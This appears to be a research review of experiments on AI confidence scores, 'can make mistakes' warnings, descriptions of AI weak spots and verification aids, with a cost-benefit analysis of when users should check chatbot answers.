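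For a confidence signal to improve answers, the user also needs a better source than the AI. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's confidence improved people's beliefs but not their answers, because they had nowhere to look things up. Participants in the medical search experiment could search the whole web. Even when other sources are available, a signal may draw attention to itself and away from them. Villavicencio and colleagues found that one type of uncertainty mark led people to check less outside the chat.

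Some researchers think a deliberately inaccurate signal could help users. Fregosi and colleagues discuss work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that making an AI appear more confident than it was could improve people's final answers. This makes sense if people react too weakly to accurate scores, as many of the skin cancer participants seem to have done. But inflated scores work by making people follow the AI more, including when it is confident and wrong. In the city photograph experiment, scores that were 10 points too high made decisions worse. Users who get enough feedback may also learn to discount inflated scores, and the company would then have to inflate them further.

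Confidence signals can also be missing when users most need them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2025 study in which language models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A man who has taken too many tablets and writes to a chatbot in a panic might get a less informative answer about the risk than someone who asks out of curiosity.

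## Do general warnings and descriptions of weak spots change reliance?

A general warning needs no confidence score, so a company can put one under every answer at almost no cost. In experiments, such warnings have somewhat changed how much people rely on AI in a few tasks and had no measurable effect in others. Descriptions of a system's weak spots look more promising because users can learn from them where to be careful, but there is little evidence for them.

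### The standard ChatGPT notice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three descriptions of patients, each written so that two diagnoses were plausible. After a student chose one of the two, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could switch. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

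Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The study was too small to rule out a sizeable effect, since its margin of error allows for the warning lowering the rate to roughly 8% or raising it to 32%. Because the cases had no clear right answer, the experiment measured how far students followed the AI, but not whether they followed it when they should have.

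*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same notice on people reading an article. The article, written by ChatGPT, made a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The first experiment had 603 participants in the United States. One group saw the notice after the article. Another group read a 174-word explanation, before the article, of why AI-generated text can be biased or false. Participants then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information and how far they agreed with claims like those in the article.

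The notice had no significant effect on either rating. The longer explanation lowered readers' trust in AI in general, but the article still influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had read no explanation.

In the second experiment, with 620 people, some participants read a short correction after the article. They learned that some of the arguments had failed a fact-check and read an outline of the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence, and combining it with an explanation beforehand left no measurable influence. But the correction alone wasn't significantly better than the explanation alone. A chatbot company can only use this method on errors it knows about.

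### A disclaimer that helped with one task

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate designs. The 400 participants answered two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers arranged for the LSAT advice to be right about half the time.

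One group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw it followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth group saw the model's reasoning without its answer and had to work out which answer the reasoning supported.

The table shows what people did with the LSAT advice when it differed from their first answer.

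| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

People who saw the disclaimer were best at telling good advice from bad. The other two designs seem to have made people warier of all advice, though the drop in following good advice could be due to chance. In the jar task, none of the three designs made people better at telling good advice from bad. No design made final answers significantly more accurate in either task.

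The result for the disclaimer is weaker than it looks in the table. It comes from only two LSAT questions. It is also one of 36 comparisons with the unchanged advice that Bo and colleagues report. About two of those would be expected to reach significance by chance, and this one barely did (p = 0.04). The researchers had asked people not to consult outside sources, so they could not "verify" anything in the usual sense. If the effect is real, it probably came from people thinking again.

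The experiment also measured people's confidence before and after the advice. Across all the groups, confidence in LSAT answers rose more when people chose wrongly whether to follow the advice than when they chose correctly. Among people who followed the advice, only those who saw the disclaimer gained significantly less confidence from bad advice than from good advice.

### Mistakes that outlast the AI

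People may also keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning prevents this. In three experiments, participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease. They judged whether images of tissue had more dark or light cells, which most people can do well without help. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of the first 60 images. It was wrong about 10 of them, all with the same mix of dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

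In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The table covers only images with the mix of cells that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
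|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI's help | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an error rate rather than an accuracy, but the first experiment found no significant difference between the two wordings. The only significant difference between groups was that students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than uninformed students in the second half of the AI phase.

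The students' beliefs about how often the AI was wrong don't explain their errors. When asked at the end for the AI's error rate, the uninformed group said 22%, those who had read "20% wrong" said 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" said 35%. The true rate was 17%, so the uninformed group had the most accurate belief, even though it had copied the most mistakes. Its members may have formed that belief too late to use it, since nobody asked them about it during the task.

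The general warning roughly halved these errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Across all 60 images in the third experiment, people with the AI got about 6% wrong whether or not they had read the warning, while people without the AI got 3% wrong.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still reduced the mistakes people carried over after the AI was turned off. At that point, unwarned participants did significantly worse than people who had never had its help, while warned participants did not. However, comparing the warned and unwarned groups is the more direct test, and they didn't differ significantly. Together with the second experiment, these results make a modest lasting benefit plausible.

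### Why might warnings do so little?

One possible reason is habituation. People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, and may do the same with a notice that never changes. Bo and colleagues suspect that fixed disclaimers work best on new or occasional users, and suggest showing them only when errors are especially likely. Neither they nor the other researchers tested this. Bo's participants spent about ten minutes on the task, and Vicente and Matute's later participants spent about fifteen. Some participants may already have been used to ChatGPT's notice, but nobody measured that. A proper test would follow people for weeks and compare a fixed notice with one that changes or appears only occasionally.

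Another reason is that a general warning doesn't help people find the error. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their readers distrusted AI but knew too little economics to spot the article's flaws. Their second experiment partly tested this by supplying some of the missing knowledge, and the article's influence fell. The tissue task fits this explanation, because doubtful participants only had to look at the image again. But the warning in that task didn't reduce errors during the AI phase of the third experiment, so an easy check isn't always enough.

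A warning may even make a company look honest and its product look more trustworthy. Blanchard and colleagues cite 2017 research showing that people who think about a persuader's tactics can come to trust the persuader more if the tactics seem credible. They say nobody has studied whether users read AI disclaimers this way. In Spearing and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's notice didn't significantly change trust, which is some evidence against a large effect in either direction.

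Kıyak and colleagues explain their own result differently. They suggest that the medical students already trusted ChatGPT too little for a warning to matter. On average, the students moved 15% of the way towards its advice, about half the average in earlier research on advice, though that research involved other people doing other tasks. To test the explanation, researchers would need to see whether the warning has more effect on students who begin with more trust. The explanation does fit Kelley and colleagues' survey, in which most people already thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

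### Telling people where an AI fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran the main test of describing an AI's failures to its users. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images, and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, one had a simulated AI, and one had the same AI with descriptions of its failures. Both groups with an AI read that it was 90% accurate.

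Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 from one weak spot and 1 of 5 from another. The third group saw a message next to each item from a weak spot, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". In the image tasks, the message could instead say how often the AI confused two categories.

| Task | The AI's weak spots | AI with descriptions, compared with no AI | AI with descriptions, compared with AI alone |
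|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points more accurate | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points more accurate | Better on woodpeckers, no significant difference overall |

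The last column tests the descriptions, since it compares people who had the same AI. The descriptions showed a clear benefit for only one of the six weak spots. People without an AI could tell the woodpeckers apart fairly well. People with the AI alone did worse because they followed its mistakes, and adding the descriptions undid that harm. With the satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time unaided and noticed the AI's errors without being told.

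The most instructive failure was on the hotel reviews, where participants who saw the descriptions averaged fewer than 22 right out of 30, the score they would have got by always copying the AI. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Participants would have got 26 right by following the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversing its answer on the weak spots. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. In the bird task, by contrast, people could easily infer the alternative answer from a message about two species that the AI confuses.

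Cabrera and colleagues also report that people relied more on the AI for ordinary items when descriptions marked the weak spots than when they had the AI alone. The increase was not clearly significant, but it would make sense, because unmarked items look safer. In this study they were safer, since 7 of the AI's 8 errors were in the marked items. But if a company knew about and described only one of its product's weak spots, the description might increase over-reliance on the product in the others.

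These descriptions were also easier to use than those on a help page. The software detected each weak spot and displayed the message when it applied, so participants didn't have to remember a list. A chatbot user who once read that Claude may get confused about current events has to remember the warning and notice when a question is about current events.

Fixing the weak spots would be better than describing them, but developers often can't. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which developers said that fixing one failure could cause others.

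### Weak spots of language models

A language model's weak spots are harder to describe because people ask it about almost anything. Researchers have tried to find them automatically by grouping similar questions, picking out groups where the model often errs, and generating a description of each group to teach to users. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why this has worked poorly. In that study, researchers sorted the questions in two datasets by existing labels and found sizeable groups on which a model was error-prone. They conclude that the errors do follow teachable patterns and that automatic methods need to get better at finding them.

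They also ran a user study, in which people who learned a model's failure patterns became better at predicting when it would be wrong, but the combined accuracy of person and model didn't improve. The researchers propose judging such teaching by how well people predict the model's errors. That is a fair test of whether people learned the patterns, but it doesn't show whether knowing them improves decisions.

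### What most of the studies didn't measure

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that messages describing where an AI tends to fail are more promising. For the second finding they rely heavily on a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which they say showed that such descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains. That is too generous, given the results on satellite images and the lack of any overall gain over the AI alone. Cabrera's participants also had no source to check, so the verification the review describes was people overriding the AI on their own judgement.

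According to the review's table, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only 6 examined verification and 2 examined scepticism. In most cases, researchers see that people followed an AI less and infer that they doubted it or checked it more. That inference is risky. In the third column of the LSAT table, people followed wrong advice less often with all three designs, but this may have been because they reread the question, distrusted the advice in general, or found it too much trouble to use.

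None of the studies compared topics within one experiment, for example by giving the same people some answers about doses and others about opening hours. A medical study can find that people are careful with medical answers, but it can't show that the topic made them careful unless it also tests a less risky one. So it remains unknown whether telling users that doses are error-prone makes them check doses in particular.

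Recording what people do while they use a chatbot would help. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) linked users' actions to how much they over-relied on a chatbot. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, 77 people used a chatbot to do a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted plausible falsehoods into its answers. The heaviest over-reliers tended to copy whole paragraphs and not read the task properly. Some hesitated over a falsehood before accepting it, and their final answers alone would not have shown that hesitation.

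### Reasons to keep the warnings

A weak warning can still be worth having if it has few drawbacks. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer added less time than the other two designs and didn't significantly reduce the use of good advice. Spearing and colleagues' correction worked better when people had already read why AI can be wrong, so a warning may prepare users for more specific information later. Warnings may also make people too distrustful. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

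Companies also have legal reasons to warn. Pieces Technologies, for example, must disclose known harms of its products under its Texas settlement. When the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require designs that help the people overseeing a system understand its limits and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. A warning is an obvious step toward meeting that duty, but the experiments give little reason to think it would be enough.

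A warning may also reduce a company's liability, but Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity. Courts have also punished lawyers who submitted citations invented by AI, treating the mistake as the lawyer's failure to verify. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations. Blanchard and colleagues take this as a sign that warnings may be insufficient when checking is optional or burdensome, though the count doesn't show how many more cases there would have been without warnings.

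Blanchard and colleagues also point out that companies that post disclaimers usually advertise the same products, and that calling a product reliable or already vetted may cancel the warning's effect. This is plausible but uncertain. In Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, a 169-word passage praising AI's access to knowledge and its makers' safeguards raised neither readers' trust in AI nor the article's influence on them.

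## When is checking an answer worth the effort?

ChatGPT's notice tells users to check important information, but not how to decide what is important enough. Checking takes time, and usually it only confirms what the chatbot wrote. It is worth the effort when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss the user avoids by finding it, and c the effort of checking. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and reveals 80% of errors.

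| Error rate | Loss from a missed error | Expected saving from a check | Worth 3 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 minutes | 4.8 minutes | Yes |
| 2% | 60 minutes | 0.96 minutes | No |
| 0.1% | 6,000 minutes (100 hours) | 4.8 minutes | Yes |

In the second row, a user who never checks loses 1.2 minutes per answer on average, which is less time than a check would take. Someone who learns that a system is better than they thought may therefore be right to check it less. The man with the headache is in a situation closer to the third row. Reading the leaflet takes him a minute and an overdose could put him in hospital, so he should check the dose even if the chatbot almost never gets doses wrong.

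Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people already weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. They point out that people rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss. On this view, over-reliance can be reasonable when the stakes are low or checking takes a lot of work.

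Low stakes are common in experiments. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong on three of six questions, and paid a 10p bonus for each right answer. For a participant who would otherwise have copied the chatbot, a perfect check of one answer would have earned 5p on average, or about 14 seconds' pay at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour. Participants who didn't check may have been right that it wasn't worth the effort.

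### How exact does the error rate need to be?

The rule can also be written as a break-even error rate, above which checking pays:

p > c / (d × L)

If checking an answer takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 60, the break-even error rate, above which checking is worthwhile, is 6.25%. A user who believes the error rate is 15% should check, and should still check after learning that it is 10%, but not after learning that it is 4%. If a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes, the break-even rate is about 1 in 1,600, so the user should check at a stated error rate of either 2% or 8%.

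People can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who looks for errors in AI drafts, with each extra minute less likely than the last to reveal one. In the main example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it does as much harm as losing 600 minutes. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the worker should check each for about 12 minutes. If 1% do, less than a minute is enough. Either way, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error afterwards. A better AI therefore saves the worker time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once errors are so rare that the worker stops checking altogether. Lijo reports that this exact result does not hold under other assumptions about how checking reveals errors.

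In the same example, a worker who believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% loses 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the damage from missed errors. A worker who makes the opposite mistake loses only 7 minutes to unnecessary checking. A user who is unsure of the rate should therefore lean towards the higher figure.

Learning the error rate from experience takes a lot of work. Lijo calculates that the worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors before being 95% confident that checking was no longer worthwhile. A company could run this test once for all its users, which is a good argument for publishing error rates.

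Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked financial figures in AI drafts. The reviewer's instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error. When told that 3% of drafts were wrong, although 30% were, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts and let a wrong figure through in 9 of the 40 (22.5%). When told the true rate, it let none through. The experiment measures how the stated error rate affects both checking and final errors, but it is limited evidence about people, who aren't given the penalties in advance and may not calculate whether checking is worthwhile.

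### Choosing which answers to check

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 10 are wrong, and a signal flags 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones. Checking an answer takes 3 minutes and reveals 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes an hour.

| What the user checks | Errors found | Loss avoided | Time spent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 answers at random | 1.6 | 96 minutes | 60 minutes | 36 minutes |
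| All 100 answers | 8 | 480 minutes | 300 minutes | 180 minutes |
| The 20 flagged answers | 6.4 | 384 minutes | 60 minutes | 324 minutes |

A user who knows only the 10% average does best to check every answer, which gains 180 minutes. Checking only the flagged answers gains 144 minutes more, because 40% of them are wrong, while the error rate among the others is only 2.5%, which is below the break-even rate. Flags can help even when the average error rate is too low to justify checking every answer. If only 4 of the 100 answers were wrong, checking them all would lose 108 minutes. But if 10 flagged answers included 3 of the 4 errors, checking those 10 would gain 114 minutes.

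Checking only the flagged answers lets more errors through (3.6 of the original 10, compared with 2 if the user checks everything), so checking everything is better again once a missed error loses the user more than 150 minutes. The benefit also depends on which errors the signal flags. Suppose missing any of the 8 flagged errors would lose the user 10 minutes and missing either of the 2 unflagged ones would lose 260, so that the average is still an hour. Checking only the flagged answers would then save a net 4 minutes, while checking everything would still save 180.

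Some answers are too doubtful to be worth checking. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that if a quick confidence score is calibrated, a slower check is worthwhile only for scores in a middle band. For example, suppose a check takes 3 minutes and is always right, accepting a wrong answer wastes 60 minutes, and rejecting a right one wastes 30. The user should reject answers with less than a 10% chance of being right, accept those with more than a 95% chance, and check the rest.

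In practice, signals often separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the one in the table, and users seldom know how reliable they are. Checking some unflagged answers gives some protection against a weak signal. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment reviews in SNAP, the US food aid programme. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, lowering the AI's chance of flagging a detectable error from 100% to 60% reduced the number of jurisdictions that met their error target from 21 to 17. When staff also reviewed unflagged cases in the ordinary way, the same change reduced the number only from 27 to 25.

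### Errors that are hard to find

The assumption that a check reveals 80% of errors may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If a check reveals 30% of errors, the expected saving at a 10% error rate falls from 4.8 minutes to 1.8, and a 3-minute check is no longer worthwhile.

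Omissions can be especially hard to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, argues that readers can check the citations in a document but can find a missing one only by redoing the work, because nothing in the document points to it. This seems too strong for experts, since the physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. But a layperson who asks about tax may not realize that the answer leaves out a deadline.

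Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Psychologists have studied this in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic result, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

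In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from other objects hardly changed, but people became more willing to answer that no target was there. Lapses of attention also seem to contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

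The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. Higher stakes help only partly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a larger reward for rare targets improved detection, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

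If chatbot errors work the same way, d falls along with p. When targets became 50 times rarer in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, the number people found fell by a factor of about 66. Searching for those targets is more like skimming a long answer for mistakes than checking a dose against a leaflet, where the two numbers either match or don't. Laboratory studies may also overestimate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and a stronger effect when people learned after every image whether they were right. Chatbot users rarely get that feedback.

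Research on automation describes a related problem, complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as monitoring a system too little, which leads to failures, and reports that it is more likely when the system is highly reliable. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch such a system's errors when they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

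Calling someone complacent requires a standard for how much they should have checked, and the cost-benefit rule provides one. Under that rule, a pharmacist who ignores a 2% error rate in doses is complacent, but a user who ignores the same rate when an error wastes an hour isn't, even if a mistake eventually gets through. Telling the pharmacist to stay alert may not be enough, because people can't pay close attention for hours, according to research cited in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

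### Passages, explanations and links

Designers can make checking worthwhile more often by making it quicker or more likely to reveal errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids in an experiment with 162 people, who judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group had the full article, one had its three most relevant paragraphs, and one had a second AI's explanation of the answer. The last two rows of the table are derived from the overall figures.

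| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong AI answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right AI answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but the explanations led people to accept most of the wrong answers. The paragraphs saved time without this drawback, but they made people reject more right answers, which the simple rule doesn't account for. If these rates held for a system that is wrong 10% of the time, people with the paragraphs would catch 8 errors in every 100 answers and reject 14 right answers, while people with the full article would catch about 7 errors and reject 8 right answers.

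The test put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, and it only sometimes objected to a wrong one. A model asked to look for mistakes might have done better. Still, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI whether or not it was right, and finds that making errors easier to spot requires information from outside the model.

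Chatbots more often provide links, but these may not help much. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a browser extension recorded the pages people opened, and only 1% of the non-AI pages came from the chatbot's links. Visiting more non-AI pages didn't predict more accurate answers, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. Consulting other AI tools did. But the researchers had set the chatbot's wrong answers in advance, so a second AI had a better chance of correcting them than it would if both AIs made the same mistakes on their own.

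People seem more willing to use evidence that is in front of them. In a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both of the evidence passages provided for every claim. However, their task was to validate the AI's answers, so they had more reason to look than most chatbot users.

A link to a source can discourage checking. People interviewed for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* took cited sources as an assurance of accuracy. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* that highly credible sources made people less likely to verify a result, and that cues to verify did not increase checking. Checking less is sensible if a credible source means the answer is more likely to be right, but the source may not support the answer, as with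 1 in 9 claims in Google's AI Overviews.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a question of an AI health assistant that gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants saw no verification aid, a small warning icon, a button they had to click to check the answer, or a button they could ignore. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who saw only the icon. Nearly half of those who could ignore the button clicked it.

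People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with. Because every participant received false information, anything that lowered trust looked like an improvement. To find out whether the button helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers would also have to test it on correct answers.

### Other people's losses and repeated use

The person who checks an answer often isn't the one who suffers from a missed error. If a mistake would lose an employee 10 minutes and a customer 10 hours, the employee may reasonably skip a check that the customer would want. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI* and show that giving workers an AI can lower the quality of their work even if they judge its accuracy correctly. Overestimating the AI makes the problem worse. A more accurate AI can also lower quality, because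 people who are poor at checking may hand over work they used to do well.

One illustration of the model is a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without an AI. With the AI, the clinician took 117 seconds per case instead of 173, but got 15 cases completely right instead of 17. A difference of two cases could easily be chance. The time saved would benefit the clinician or the hospital, while any extra mistakes would harm patients. An employer can make checking more worthwhile for the clinician by rewarding it, if the employer can observe it.

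The rule also treats each answer separately, but *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) shows that a rule for single steps is not enough when errors carry over from one step to the next. Suppose a user builds a budget in ten steps with a chatbot, and each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error that affects everything after it. If an error in a step would waste an hour, no single step is worth a 3-minute check. But the final budget has an 18% chance of being wrong, so checking it once would save almost 9 minutes on average.

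Repeated use of an AI may also make people worse at checking. Over a month, 67 people in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) judged whether news items were real or fake. Discussing the items with an AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average during the sessions, but by the fourth week they did 15.3% worse on new items without help. Boredom with the task could explain some of the decline. If the AI was responsible, skipping a check also makes a user's later checks less effective, so it is sometimes worth checking an answer just to stay in practice.

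## Do better-calibrated beliefs make people check more?

Telling users how often a chatbot is wrong can improve their decisions only if they then estimate its error rate more accurately and use its answers differently as a result.

More accurate beliefs shouldn't always lead to more checking, because people who overestimated the error rate may be right to check less. A message that corrects both overestimates and underestimates could therefore change many people's behaviour without changing the average amount of checking.

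### Closer guesses, similar decisions

In their experiment with the faces, Kovach and colleagues measured beliefs as well as decisions, which few others have done. They told 188 of the 377 participants, chosen at random, that the AI was right about 76% of the time, did better than most humans but worse than the very best, and used only the photograph. With every verdict, these participants also saw how often the AI was right about people over 21 and people under 21. The other 189 received none of this information. After judging all 160 faces, everyone estimated how often the AI had been right.

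| What participants estimated | True figure | Average error, informed group | Average error, uninformed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 76% | 13.8 points | 18.4 points |
| Accuracy of "over" verdicts | 73% | 14.4 points | 20.5 points |
| Accuracy of "under" verdicts | 80% | 21.6 points | 26.6 points |

The informed group's estimates were closer to the truth on all three measures, but its average estimate of overall accuracy was 68.2%, close to the uninformed group's 67.0%. This can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For example, two people who guess 56% and 96% are right on average, though each is 20 points off. The information seems to have reduced the number of guesses that were far off without changing the average much.

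Informing participants also worked less well than one might hope. They had read the correct figure about 40 minutes earlier, but their estimates were still off by almost 14 points. Some had probably forgotten it, and others may not have believed it.

The two groups then used the AI's verdicts in much the same way, and their final accuracy didn't differ significantly. Across the whole experiment, participants left their first estimate unchanged 79% of the time. They changed it most when they felt sure and the AI's verdict contradicted them. People who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised it from 2.5% to about 32%, on average, when the verdict was "over". Participants' estimates were on the right side of 50% for 62% of the faces before the verdict and 66% after it. About nine in ten participants would have done better by copying the AI's verdicts.

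Beliefs about accuracy may still affect decisions. The average belief differed by only about one point, so we would expect little difference in average reliance. A change in belief also matters only in some cases. Suppose a participant is 70% sure that someone is under 21, and the AI's answer is "over". If the AI is equally accurate for both age groups and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, she should accept its answer if she thinks it is right more than 70% of the time. Raising her estimate of its accuracy from 67% to 76% would then change her answer, but it wouldn't if she were 60% or 90% sure.

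Two other results are harder to explain this way. Informed participants thought "over" verdicts were about 6 points more reliable than uninformed participants did, but they didn't revise their estimates noticeably more. In a pilot, Kovach and colleagues told people how often each kind of verdict was right, which is the figure people need when they see a verdict. They again found no difference in behaviour.

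Participants in this experiment had only the photograph and the AI's verdict, so they could not check whether the verdict was right. The results therefore cover beliefs and reliance, but not checking.

### Clicks and searches

Villavicencio and colleagues did measure checking. Their 192 participants, nearly all graduates and none with a medical job, each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. For each question, they saw an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could click on links in the answer or use a Google search panel on the same page, and software logged both.

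The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. In the fourth group's display, words the model had been less certain about had a darker red background.

The table shows the share of questions on which participants did each thing. The first two rows come from the software's logs and the third from participants' own reports.

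| | No scores | One score per answer | Scores on reasoning steps | Scores on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link | 56% | No significant change | 32% | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34% | No significant change | 25% | No significant change |
| Said they had relied on the AI's answer | 68% | 65% | 74% | 64% |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Gave the right answer | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

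The single score didn't increase checking overall, although it did prompt some people to check more. One participant wrote, "At around 50%, I had to really dig". Scores on reasoning steps reduced checking, and none of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who could inspect the AI's reasoning treated that as checking and felt less need to look elsewhere.

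They see this as a risk, but the checks people skipped may not have been very useful. People who saw scores on reasoning steps searched the web for about 15% of the questions the AI got right and about a third of those it got wrong. The group without scores searched about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, so the scores seem to have mostly reduced searches on answers that didn't need checking. When the AI was wrong, people who saw scores on steps also got nearly as many questions right as the group without scores (49% against 53%). This reading is tentative because the AI's right and wrong answers were to different questions.

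Link clicks fairly clearly fell, but the corresponding figures are too inconsistent to show by how much. According to the paper's text, the group with scores on steps clicked a link on 11.8% of questions when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, but these can't average out to the overall figure of 31.8%. A table in the paper gives 20.2% and 36.6%. The margin of error for another click figure in that table extends above 100%, so the table may count clicks per question instead of the share of questions with a click.

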